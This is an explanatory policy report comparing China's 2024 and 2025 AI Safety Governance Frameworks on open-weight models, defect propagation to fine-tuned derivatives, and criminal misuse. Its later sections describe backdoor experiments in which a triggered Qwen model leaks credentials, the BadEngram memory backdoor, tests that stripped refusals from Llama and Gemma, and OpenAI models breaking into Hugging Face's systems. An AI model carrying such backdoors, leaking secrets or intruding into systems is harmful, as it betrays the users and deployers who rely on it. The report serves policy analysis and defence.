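# Open-source AI in China's 2024 and 2025 AI Safety Governance Frameworks

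## What are the two frameworks, and where does each mention open source?

The AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架) is a Chinese guidance document on AI risks and ways to reduce them. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes many of China's technical AI standards, published Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024 and a revision, Framework 2.0, on 15 September 2025. A third version followed on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

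In the year between the first two versions, Chinese companies released a great many AI models that anyone could download for free. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan and Singer (2025) write that this spread is why Framework 2.0 says much more than its predecessor about governing open models.

### Terms

A foundation model is a large general model that serves as the base for other models and products. Zhou Hui (2024) discusses the platforms behind these models in a Chinese law article, *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理*. Zhou attributes the models' adaptability to huge training sets and self-supervised learning, and adds that their risks can spread through downstream applications into society.

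The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has them can run the model and alter it. Fine-tuning is training a model further on new data to change its behaviour. For example, a software firm might fine-tune a general model on medical texts to get an assistant for doctors. The result is a derivative model, a term that also covers models made by altering another model's weights in other ways. Fine-tuning does not always require having the weights, since some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service while keeping the weights on their own servers.

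An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy report on such models, defines them in much the same way (it calls the weights "parameters") and notes that others can then fine-tune or repurpose them.

The frameworks use the term "open-source", in Chinese 开源. In software, it means that the developers publish the source code under a licence that lets others use and change it. This meaning fits AI models badly, because a company can publish a model's weights but keep the training data and training code private. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a Chinese research report on the website of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, notes considerable disagreement over the definition of open-source AI. Many writers use "open-source" and "open-weight" interchangeably. *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, describes the Chinese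 company Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 as open-weight in the text but has "Open-Source AI" in its subtitle. Sheehan and Singer also switch between the terms when they describe Framework 2.0.

Framework 1.0 does not define "open-source". For the risks discussed here, the sensible reading is "open-weight", because those risks depend on other people having the weights, regardless of the licence terms or whether the training data are public. Clause 5.5 is broader because it covers AI technologies in general.

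The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security". The English text of Framework 1.0 switches between the two, sometimes within a single heading, so the choice of one over the other is weak evidence of a difference in meaning.

### Who wrote them, and for whom

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet, data and AI regulator, backed both versions. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary that also translates the official 2025 announcement, says the CAC orchestrated the release of Framework 1.0 while TC260 led the drafting and gathered input from across the AI community. The English text, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), as republished by a European standardisation project in China, carries the committee's name but no list of contributing institutes or companies,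 so it is harder to establish who gave that input.

According to the CAC's announcement, CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre, organised AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write Framework 2.0 under the CAC's guidance. MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025) describes the same division of labour. The lead therefore passed from TC260, a standards committee, to a body that normally handles cyberattacks and network failures, though the framework remains a TC260 technical document. Sheehan and Singer place both organisations under the CAC, so the change was more in who led the drafting than in who oversaw it.

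Sheehan and Singer report that the acknowledgments in Framework 2.0 include China's most influential government-adjacent technical organisations, leading laboratories and universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Alibaba publishes the Qwen family of open-weight models, so at least one acknowledged company had a direct commercial interest in what the text said about open models. The acknowledgments do not show what any company asked for or received.

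Sources disagree somewhat about the intended audience. TC260 opens Framework 1.0 with a list that includes governments, international organisations, companies, research institutes and individuals, and ties the document to the Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government's proposal for international cooperation on AI. Both versions came with an official English translation. Geopolitechs sees a shift from a domestic focus in 2024 towards an international presence in 2025. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), written for the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, also stresses cooperation across borders.

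Sheehan and Singer consider the same facts but conclude instead that the main readers are Chinese standards bodies, ministries and AI developers. The release took place at China's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, where China presented a different initiative. The first framework had also already led to domestic standards. Their reading is better supported, because developing standards takes more work than adding a translation and a preamble. The intended audience also matters for open models, because a text written for Chinese standards bodies is more likely to lead to requirements on the Chinese companies that release them.

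### Legal status

Neither version is binding. In Framework 1.0, TC260 lists measures that developers, providers and users "should" take, with no penalties for those who do not. Geopolitechs calls that version a governance toolbox rather than a new hard law. Sheehan and Singer say Framework 2.0 is not a binding regulatory document, and compare it with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also includes Framework 2.0 among initiatives that offer non-binding guidance.

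Although Framework 1.0 is non-binding, TC260 followed it four months later, in January 2025, with a draft plan of the technical standards it would need. By October 2025, when Sheehan and Singer wrote, some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect. They expect China to turn this kind of guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States does. Geopolitechs adds a political reason for the non-binding format: the CAC has been in no hurry to make new binding law since its rules on generative AI, and annual updates to the framework let it keep its influence in the meantime.

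### How the frameworks work

Both frameworks are organized as risk registers. They list risks, pair them with technical countermeasures, add wider governance measures for governments and industry, and end with safety guidelines for the people who build and use AI.

Chapter 3 of Framework 1.0 lists 26 risks, 13 in the technology itself (models and algorithms, data, AI systems) and 13 in its applications (cyberspace, the real world, cognition, ethics). Chapter 4 covers technical countermeasures, chapter 5 covers ten governance measures, such as research on explainability and an emergency response mechanism for AI incidents, and chapter 6 gives safety guidelines. A table at the end lists each risk with the numbers of the matching countermeasures and the relevant governance measures.

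Clause 3.1.2(b), for example, covers the risk of poisoned training data, which an attacker has tampered with so that the model learns something wrong. The table lists five countermeasures for this risk, 4.1.2(b) to (f). The most useful is the advice in (e) to use truthful and diverse data from legitimate sources and to filter out bad data. The matching governance measure is better regulation of data security and personal information. Under clause 6.1(b), developers should make sure that their data sources are clear and set up a procedure for managing data security.

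The table's pairing of risks with countermeasures can be loose. One of those five countermeasures against poisoned or improper data, 4.1.2(f), concerns cross-border data flows and export controls on AI models and has no evident bearing on poisoning. A countermeasure listed next to a risk therefore may not reduce that risk, and each pair needs to be checked individually.

Framework 2.0 keeps this design. Sheehan and Singer describe cross-referenced sections on principles, a layered taxonomy of nearly thirty risks, technical mitigations and governance measures, with the pairing of risks and countermeasures at the core. Lin's outline is similar. The total number of risks therefore grew by only a few. The drafters made larger changes to how they sorted the risks and arranged the advice.

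### What changed in 2025

Framework 1.0 divides risks into two classes, "inherent" risks, which come from the technology, and risks in application. Framework 2.0 adds a third class, called derivative risks from AI applications, which covers the knock-on effects of widespread AI use on society and the environment. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from the same European standardisation project, gives as examples the replacement of jobs, pressure on energy and other resources, and threats to education and innovation. The term does not refer to derivative models, so a flaw that passes from a base model to a fine-tuned copy is not a derivative risk.

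In clause 1.2 of the 2024 framework, TC260 describes AI risks from two perspectives, the technology itself and its application, and chapter 3 is divided the same way. SESEC and Jiang (2025), in the *China Daily* article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, both treat the third class, derivative risks, as new in 2025, as does the Chinese law scholar Wen Yuheng, whose account of the successive versions appears in OhmyNews' Korean article *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*. Geopolitechs, however, lists inherent, application and derivative risks as the three types in Framework 1.0. Its examples of derivative risks include job losses, the electricity use of data centres and students' loss of creativity. The 2024 text doesn't mention electricity use or students' creativity. It does mention disruption of the social order and AI beyond human control, but as "ethical risks" within the application class (clause 3.2.4),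 which may explain the confusion.

The next change was risk grading. Clause 5.1 of Framework 1.0 already has the idea that authorities should classify and grade AI systems by their features, functions and application scenarios, and should register those above some threshold of computing and reasoning capacity. TC260 set no grades there and put no number on the threshold. Framework 2.0 has a scale for the risks themselves, with five levels that SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Three factors decide the level:

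- the application scenario, that is, what people use the AI for;
- the level of intelligence of the system;
- the scale of the application.

On these criteria, the same model could rank low as a shop's chat assistant and far higher in a power grid's control room. Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer report a rule for combining the factors or thresholds between the levels. Sheehan and Singer find the system high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and note that its drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt it to their field. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on the subject.

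The risk-grading scale fits open-weight models poorly because two of its three factors, scenario and scale, describe how a model is used rather than the model itself. A company that runs its model as an online service can observe both, but one that publishes the weights often cannot know either at release and has little influence over either factor afterwards. Unless the formal standard deals with this, the deployer will usually be best placed to grade an open model's risk, which doesn't help much when the deployer is the source of that risk.

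The two frameworks also organize their safety guidelines differently. Framework 1.0 groups them by actor, with ten for developers of models and algorithms, ten for service providers, nine for users in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure, and six for the general public. Framework 2.0 groups them by the life cycle of an AI system, which Geopolitechs divides into research and development, deployment, operation and use. SESEC sees this as a way to leave fewer gaps and match how companies develop products. Lin reports that Framework 2.0 still assigns responsibilities to developers, service providers and users.

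It is less clear than the commentary suggests how much of the advice is new. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in the 2025 guidelines and presents them as a step up from general advice, but the 2024 guidelines contain 35, so the count doesn't show whether the measures became more specific. Some of its examples of new detail also have precedents in the 2024 text. Clause 6.1(f) includes the ability to return to an earlier version of a product, and clauses 6.4(c) and 6.4(f) warn users about sensitive data and excessive use. Still, Sheehan and Singer, like SESEC, find the revised document more detailed as a whole, and the individual measures may well be more specific.

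Framework 2.0 also adds a governance principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control, and an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. The first principle listed there is human control over AI systems.

### The clauses on open source and model reuse

The table below shows where each version addresses open source or the reuse of existing models. The Framework 1.0 rows come from its English text. The Framework 2.0 rows come from secondary accounts by the writers named in the second column, who do not give clause numbers. These rows may be incomplete, so the 2025 text may contain relevant clauses that the table omits.

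| Version | Clause | Subject | Warning or encouragement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.2.1(e) | Security flaws that pass from foundation models to downstream models | Warning |
| 1.0 | 5.5 | Release of AI technologies under open-source terms, as part of supply-chain security | Encouragement |
| 1.0 | 6.2(e) | Checks by service providers that responsibility remains traceable to any model reused within another | Neither (a safeguard) |
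| 1.0 | Closing table, row on model reuse | Countermeasures for the risk in 3.2.1(e), namely 4.2.1(a) and (b) | Neither (a cross-reference) |
| 2.0 | Preface, in Jiang's paraphrase | Open-sourcing of efficient lightweight models, which has made AI easier to deploy | Neither (a reason for the revision) |
| 2.0 | Risk list; no number in Sheehan and Singer | Spread and amplification of model defects downstream | Warning |
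| 2.0 | Risk list; no number in Sheehan and Singer | Criminals' training of "malicious models" from open-source foundation models | Warning |
| 2.0 | Countermeasures; no number in Sheehan and Singer | Assessment of flaws that spread from foundation models and open-source models | Neither (a safeguard) |
| 2.0 | Governance measures; no number in Geopolitechs | Open-source and supply-chain security | Unclear from the summary |

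The English text of Framework 1.0 uses the term "open-source" once, in clause 5.5, as something to promote. The other three rows for that version are included because they cover models built on other models, which is how most people use open weights. They apply equally to a closed model that a customer fine-tunes through its owner's online service. In 2024, then, TC260 warned about reuse and recommended open source, but did not connect the two. In the 2025 text, according to Sheehan and Singer, the warnings explicitly mention open-source models.

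The table leaves out a few clauses of Framework 1.0 that come close to open source without naming it. In clause 1.4, TC260 calls for "open platforms", by which it means international cooperation. Clause 3.1.3(a) covers vulnerabilities and backdoors in the libraries and toolkits that developers use, many of which are open source in practice. Clause 4.1.2(f) requires anyone who provides AI models abroad to comply with export controls. Read broadly, that could cover a company that posts its models' weights on a public website, but TC260 did not say whether publishing models counts as providing them abroad.

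## How does each version treat defects passed on to derivative models?

Defect propagation occurs when a base model's flaws pass to its derivative models. TC260's Framework 1.0 covers it in clause 3.2.1(e), "Risks of security flaw transmission caused by model reuse". In two sentences, the framework notes that developers often build AI applications by fine-tuning or re-engineering a foundation model, and warns that security flaws in the foundation model "will lead to risk transmission to downstream models".

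Sheehan and Singer paraphrase the equivalent warning in Framework 2.0, so their account does not establish the official Chinese or English wording.

| | Framework 1.0, clause 3.2.1(e) | Framework 2.0, according to Sheehan and Singer |
|---|---|---|
| What passes on | "Security flaws" | Model defects |
| Where it comes from | Foundation models, open or closed | Open-source base models |
| What happens | Transmission to downstream models | Downstream propagation and amplification |
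| Risk class | Application risks (cyberspace) | Not stated |

It is hard to tell whether "defects" covers more than "security flaws". Sheehan and Singer quote the matching countermeasure, which still refers to "security flaws propagation" and mentions "foundation models and open-source models" together. The drafters therefore seem to have added open-source models to the 2024 warning and kept the general concern about foundation models.

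Amplification is the clearer addition. Sheehan and Singer explain it as a cascade in which vulnerabilities in an open-source base model spread as users fine-tune and deploy it. This fits the preface's point about lightweight models, as reported by China Daily, because a model's flaws can spread to more copies when more organisations can afford to run and adapt it.

It is unclear whether the risk moved to another class in 2025, because neither SESEC nor Geopolitechs gives its place in the new list. In 2024, TC260 put it among the application risks even though the flaw starts in the model, presumably because the flaw spreads when people reuse the model. The risk does not fit the new class of derivative risks, but it could have moved to the inherent class. That would tie it more closely to the duties of the base model's developer, because Framework 1.0 places the advice to remove flaws during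 development in that class.

### How a flaw reaches a product

Take the software firm from the earlier example, which fine-tunes a general model on medical texts to make an assistant for doctors. A flaw could reach the doctors in five steps:

1. The flaw enters the base model during training. It ends up in the weights, usually spread over many numbers, so nobody can delete it the way a programmer deletes a faulty line of code.
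2. The developer publishes the weights. Other people may compress the model, merge it with another or repackage it before the firm downloads a copy, and they can add flaws of their own.
3. The firm fine-tunes its copy. This changes some of the weights, but the starting point is still the flawed model.
4. The firm builds a product around the derivative model. It adds instructions, filters and perhaps access to patient records.
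5. Hospitals install the product. Any flaw that the fine-tuning and the filters did not remove is now in use there.

The third step largely decides whether the flaw survives. If θ stands for the base weights and Δ for the changes made in fine-tuning, the derivative model's weights are:

θ′ = θ + Δ

Fine-tuning adjusts Δ to reduce the model's errors on the new data, here the medical texts. If the base model often gets a drug's name wrong, those texts will probably correct it. But a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that starts only when a particular trigger appears in the input. If the medical texts never contain the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors there for training to correct. Fine-tuning could still damage the backdoor by accident, since the same weights serve many behaviours. This is less likely when developers leave the base weights unchanged and train only a small add-on, as many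 do.

The statement in clause 3.2.1(e) that a flaw "will" be passed on to derivative models is therefore too strong. They usually inherit flaws that the new data do not address, but not always.

Closed models pass on flaws in the same way as open ones, but the two differ in who controls the safeguards. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) covers joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA that makes this point. Closed models often come with guardrails and security monitoring from the provider, whereas open-weight models often come as bare files. Anyone who holds the weights can also alter or remove the model's safety behaviour. The 2024 framework's neutral wording therefore describes the inheritance of flaws correctly, and the 2025 framework's emphasis on open source makes sense because no single provider can monitor all the copies.

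### Different kinds of flaw

TC260 does not define the broad term "security flaw" in clause 3.2.1(e). Other clauses of Framework 1.0 cover at least five kinds of flaw that could affect a derivative model, and fine-tuning affects each differently.

| Flaw | Where it sits | Closest clause in Framework 1.0 | Likely effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | Weights | 3.1.1(d) | Often little, if the new data lack the trigger |
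| Poisoned training data | Data, and then weights | 3.1.2(b) | Depends on whether the new data correct the false pattern |
| Weak refusals | Weights | 3.2.1(a) | Can cause the flaw or make it worse |
| Bias | Weights | 3.1.1(b) | Can reduce it or add to it |
| Software vulnerability | Libraries, toolkits and platforms | 3.1.3(a) | None |

Clause 3.1.1(d) covers theft of and tampering with a model's parameters, including "backdoor injection". The harms TC260 lists there are intellectual property infringement, leaked business secrets, wrong decisions and operational failures, which mostly affect the model's owner and direct users. The clause extends to users of a derivative model only when read together with 3.2.1(e).

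Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor. In clause 3.1.2(b), TC260 warns that poisoning can make a model less accurate and reliable. That fits crude sabotage better than a backdoor, which is most useful to an attacker if the model works normally until the backdoor is triggered. A company that looks only for a drop in accuracy could easily miss a backdoor.

Chinese officials also worry about poisoning for political reasons. *陸開源AI拓展海外市場 北京憂「數據投毒」等風險* (United Daily News, 2026) relays a New York Times report on a cybersecurity conference in Beijing where participants discussed data poisoning. The authorities are concerned that attackers could feed chatbots manipulated data to get "politically subversive" answers, for example about protests in China. A Chinese regulator would consider such answers a defect, though many users abroad would consider them accurate. Not all such manipulation passes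 to derivative models. If a chatbot reads a false web page while answering a question, its weights don't change, so a model fine-tuned from it doesn't inherit the false information.

Weak refusals fit the wording of clause 3.2.1(e) least well. Developers train most chat models to decline harmful requests, such as help with a cyberattack. A base model may do this badly and pass the weakness on. But according to the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance that Help Net Security describes, fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can also weaken its built-in protections without reducing its performance on tasks. The medical assistant could answer doctors' questions better than the base model and also be easier to misuse, even if the base model had no such flaw. The 2024 clause covers flaws that start in the foundation model but not those that reuse creates.

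It is also doubtful whether the clause covers bias. In clause 4.1.1(b), TC260 advises developers to eliminate "security flaws and discrimination tendencies", which suggests that it regards them as separate problems. On that reading, a hiring tool that inherits a base model's bias against an ethnic group falls under clause 3.1.1(b), on bias, rather than 3.2.1(e). This argument is weak because the English translation of 安全 is uncertain. The distinction also has no technical basis, since bias is stored in the weights and passes to derivative models in the same way as security flaws. If Framework 2.0 uses "defects" in the general sense, the change closed a real gap.

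Clause 3.1.3(a) covers software vulnerabilities, which spread through shared code rather than from a model to its derivatives. Two products that use the same library can share a vulnerability even if their models are unrelated. A company can also switch to safe software and still have a backdoor in its model's weights. The distinction is not always clear, because some model files can contain code that runs when somebody loads them.

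### What amplification can mean

An invented example shows how one flaw can become hundreds. Suppose that an open-weight base model has a flaw and that developers make 50 derivative models from it. Fine-tuning happens to remove the flaw from 10 of them, so 40 inherit it. Each of those 40 goes into 10 products, which makes 400. In 10% of these products a filter blocks the flaw, and the other 90% keep it:

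50 × 0.8 × 10 × 0.9 = 360 flawed products

In this example, the share of flawed items falls at each stage, to 80% of the derivative models and then 72% of the 500 products built on them. The number of flawed items still rises from one to 40 to 360, so a flaw can spread widely even when some developers remove it and none makes it worse. An attacker who learns to exploit the flaw may then be able to attack hundreds of products with the same method.

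The total depends heavily on how often flaws survive fine-tuning. If only five of the 50 derivative models inherited the flaw, there would be 45 flawed products instead of 360.

Amplification could also mean that the flaw does more harm in the product than in the base model. A backdoor might make a chatbot produce false statements, but in a program that can read files and send messages, it could leak passwords. Sheehan and Singer's description of a cascade fits the growth in numbers better, though the drafters may have had both meanings in mind.

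### Evidence from backdoor experiments

Two experiments from 2026, both reported by Help Net Security, show that planting a backdoor in an open-weight model can take few resources. In one, the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. When the researchers ran the model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line programming tool, and the trigger appeared, the model leaked the project's credentials, the secret keys to its systems. The researchers concluded that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a backdoor.

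This experiment supports Framework 2.0's concern about open-source models more directly than it supports clause 3.2.1(e). ProjectDiscovery altered a copy of the finished model, so it did not need access to Alibaba's training process. If an attacker uploaded a copy altered this way, anyone who built on it would be exposed to the backdoor, even though Alibaba's original was clean. The flaw would have entered partway down the chain, whereas the 2024 clause describes flaws that start in the foundation model. The leaked credentials also illustrate the second meaning of amplification, since a model can leak keys only if somebody has connected it to a tool that can access them.

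The other experiment, by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, targeted a built-in memory for looking up learned information. Some recent models have one, among them Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers' attack, BadEngram, plants a backdoor by changing this memory. In a controlled experiment, the changes affected about 0.02% of the model's parameters. In a separate test, the researchers confined a backdoor to the memory of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

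Help Net Security describes the BadEngram backdoor as lasting, which is some support for the idea that such flaws could pass to derivative models. A developer who fine-tunes other parts of the model and leaves the memory alone would have no obvious way to remove it. But a developer who also retrains the memory might overwrite the backdoor, and the 0.02% figure measures how much the attacker changed, not how often the backdoor survives. The two experiments suggest that an attacker could plausibly produce a flawed model for others to build on with few resources. Neither gives a realistic value for the 80% in the invented example, so the size of the cascade is still a guess.

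### Can outsiders find the flaws?

Supporters of open models argue that openness also helps people find and repair defects. Yuyuan Tantian's *全球下載量破百億 中國AI大模型開源力破西方偏見* (2026), a commentary from a social media account of China's state broadcaster, calls this "self-healing". Researchers, companies and independent developers can examine an open model's behaviour, find vulnerabilities and build protections without waiting for one provider to issue an update. The commentary puts total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion and argues that more users mean more chances to fix defects.

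This argument has some merit, especially since developers are not always good at checking their own models. Zhou wants the platforms behind foundation models to take a leading role in safety, but lists among the obstacles a shortage of computing power for tests, the difficulty of assessing risks and the platforms' self-interest. Outside researchers don't share the developer's interest in a quick release. The backdoor experiments, for example, depended on access to a model's weights.

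Outside scrutiny catches some kinds of flaw more easily than others. Users can notice bias or weak refusals if they ask the right questions, and they can compare a derivative model's answers with those of its base model. Backdoors are much harder to find. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an article for the security company Trend Micro, write that backdoors are nearly invisible to code review and to automated analysis of a program's code. The malicious behaviour is a statistical pattern in the weights, so there is no suspicious line of code to find. Trend Micro sells security products and so has an interest in emphasising such threats, but the technical point is sound.

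Testing a model by trial and error is not much better. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 32 years. People who have the weights can look for shortcuts, such as unusual patterns inside the model, which is a real advantage over testing a closed model through an online service. But this takes specialist work, and having many ordinary users download the model does little to replace that work.

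Poisoned training data are another obstacle. Help Net Security quotes researchers at the security company F5 Labs as saying that developers of Chinese open-weight models usually don't disclose the training data and that nobody can guarantee the integrity of the training process. Without the data, outsiders can test the finished model but can't look for the documents that corrupted it. The argument from outside scrutiny is therefore stronger for fully open-source models than for models that are only open-weight.

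The amount of testing done in practice also matters. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. Safety test results had been published for only 3.6% of the models, or about 31. Some of the others may also have been tested, but a developer choosing a base model can't use unpublished results.

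Defenders of openness often point instead to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform. According to Yuyuan Tantian, Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models but kept running into obstacles. It then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis within hours. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware group can.

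The incident is good evidence that open models can help defenders, but it has little bearing on how defects pass to derivative models. The Hugging Face team used GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack and did not find or repair a flaw in GLM-5.2 itself. When outsiders do find a flaw in a base model, someone still has to tell the developers of its derivative models, who would have to fix their own copies. The original developer may not know who they are. Yuyuan Tantian acknowledges part of this problem and calls for rules on who discloses vulnerabilities and who is responsible for derivative versions after a model's release.

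## How does each version treat criminal misuse of open models?

Framework 1.0 treats criminal misuse as a risk of AI in general. Its three clauses on cyberattacks, crime and weapons don't distinguish between models that anyone can download and models that a company runs as an online service. Framework 2.0 adds a warning that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train their own models.

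### The three clauses of 2024

Clause 3.2.1(d), on cyberattacks, lists tasks that AI can automate or speed up, including finding vulnerabilities, cracking passwords, writing malicious code, sending phishing emails and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access). TC260 concludes that these uses "lower the threshold for cyberattacks" and make defence harder.

Clause 3.2.2(b) covers "traditional illegal or criminal activities", with terrorism, violence, gambling and drugs as examples. AI might teach someone criminal techniques, help conceal a crime or produce tools for one. Fraud is not among the examples, but other clauses cover some of its methods, such as phishing in 3.2.1(d) and fake faces and voices that defeat identity checks in 3.2.1(b).

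Clause 3.2.2(c) covers dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The clause also covers cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities, so cyberattacks appear twice in the 2024 list, as a danger in cyberspace and as a threat to national security.

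These clauses also apply to open models. A criminal who downloads a model and uses it to write phishing emails falls under 3.2.1(d), for example. But nothing in the clauses suggests that the way a company releases a model affects the risk. Two of them are about AI helping less skilled people do harm, yet TC260 did not mention free models with no supervision, which would seem an obvious case.

Clause 3.2.1(a), on harmful content, comes a little closer to addressing criminal misuse of open models. TC260 warns that a model may respond to harmful inputs with illegal or damaging information if it lacks "robust security mechanisms". The provider of an online service can maintain those mechanisms, but anyone who downloads a model decides whether to have any, so they offer little protection when that person is a criminal.

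### The "malicious models" claim

According to Sheehan and Singer, Framework 2.0 warns that releasing foundation models as open source will make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models.'" They discuss this as another risk of open-source models, right after the spread of defects to derivative models, but do not give its clause number or risk class.

The clauses in the 2024 framework describe criminals as users of AI, who might, for example, ask a chatbot for a phishing email and be refused. A claim in the 2025 framework instead describes them as developers who can produce a model that doesn't refuse such requests.

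It is unclear what "train" covers. The drafters probably meant changing an existing model, since training one from scratch is very expensive and would not require anyone else's foundation model. A criminal could fine-tune a model on material such as fraud scripts to make it better at a particular crime, or remove its refusals, which makes it more willing to help but no more capable. Most of the public evidence is about removing refusals.

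Some criminal chatbots may not be malicious models in this sense. A seller can add hidden instructions that push an ordinary model to ignore its rules, and give the product a sinister name, without training the model. The backdoored models discussed earlier are also a separate problem, because their victim is the person who downloads them.

### The clause on weapons knowledge

Framework 2.0 also includes a warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to missiles and to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Under this risk, extremists and terrorists could use the "retrieval-augmented generation capabilities" of AI systems to learn about such weapons. Sheehan and Singer, who quote the warning, discuss it under catastrophic risks, separately from open-source models.

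In retrieval-augmented generation, an AI system searches a set of documents or the web and passes what it finds to the model, which uses it to write an answer. This lets the model discuss facts it never saw in training. A company might use it to let a chatbot answer questions about its internal manuals.

The quoted passages mention retrieval by AI systems but not open models. They are only fragments of the clause, so the full text could connect the two. Sheehan and Singer discuss the two subjects separately, which is weak evidence that the full text doesn't connect them.

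In practice, open weights matter here, though less for retrieval than for what the model already knows. Someone running an open model can connect it to any documents without a company filtering the searches or answers, but they still have to find the documents, and the model mainly saves time in reading and explaining them. Knowledge from training, by contrast, is already in the weights. Sheehan and Singer read the clause as acknowledging that modern training inevitably includes dual-use knowledge. If so, anyone who downloads the weights gets that knowledge and can try to remove the refusals meant to protect it. Leaving weapons data out of the training set, one of the proposed countermeasures, would reduce what the model knows but would not stop it from retrieving documents.

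Framework 1.0 already included AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI, in clauses 3.2.2(c) and 3.2.4(c). The 2025 discussion of extreme risks adds the explicit reference to extremists and terrorists, where the 2024 clause mentions "non-experts", and the concern about retrieval. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology whom Sheehan and Singer quote, considers this discussion one of the most important updates, but he gives the 2025 text too much credit when he writes that it brought such dangers into policy considerations.

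Chinese researchers have continued to discuss this risk without focusing on open models. In March 2026, after talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, CISS published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a collection of essays on the misuse of AI by non-state actors. The introduction warns that terrorist organisations and transnational criminal groups could misuse frontier AI, and attributes the danger to how large models change people's access to expertise. One essay covers disagreements over how serious the risk is.

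### What changes when the weights are public

A phishing email does the same damage whether an open or a closed model wrote it, but what the model's developer can do to prevent the next one depends on whether the model is open.

| Control | Model run by its developer as an online service | Model downloaded and run by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | The developer can check who customers are and close their accounts | The user needs no account with the developer |
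| Logs | The developer can keep records of requests and look for signs of crime | The developer receives no records |
| Output filters | The developer can block harmful answers | The user can choose to have no filter |
| Refusals from safety training | Customers cannot directly change the weights | The user can change the weights and undo the training |

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, describes several of these controls in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). In 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring developers to verify their identity before using its most advanced models. Microsoft added software to its cloud service to detect attempts to trick a model with hidden or manipulative instructions. Companies can also put invisible watermarks in a model's output to help trace misuse to a particular user. These controls all require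 that someone other than the criminal runs the system.

CAICT's report similarly warns that open-sourcing makes AI easier to obtain and misuse. It adds that simple safeguards on the provider's side are hard to apply because many parties stand between the original developer and the eventual harm.

The last row of the table matters most for the "malicious models" claim. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in its weights, so anyone who has the weights can remove it. Customers can also change a model's behaviour through a company's online fine-tuning service, but the company can inspect their training data and test the fine-tuned model before they use it.

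The table shows the extreme case of a user who runs everything privately. The largest open models need more computing power than most people own, and a cloud company can close the account of a criminal who rents it. Websites that host altered models can delete them but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. These companies can make misuse harder, but they cannot control a small model on a criminal's own laptop either.

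### Evidence that people can remove the safeguards

In May 2026, the Financial Times published the results of tests it ran with Alice, an AI safety group (syndicated in the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). The Financial Times used a free tool from GitHub, a code-sharing website, to remove the safeguards from Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, without specialist hardware.

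The altered Llama model then answered questions the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about attacking a crowd with toxic gas, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the newspaper that removing safeguards used to require more knowledge and persistence but was now "much easier for the average person".

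This is strong evidence that removing refusals takes few resources, the most easily tested part of the 2025 claim. Google did not dispute it, calling the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and saying it evaluates its open models rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses its models' capabilities first and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient protections.

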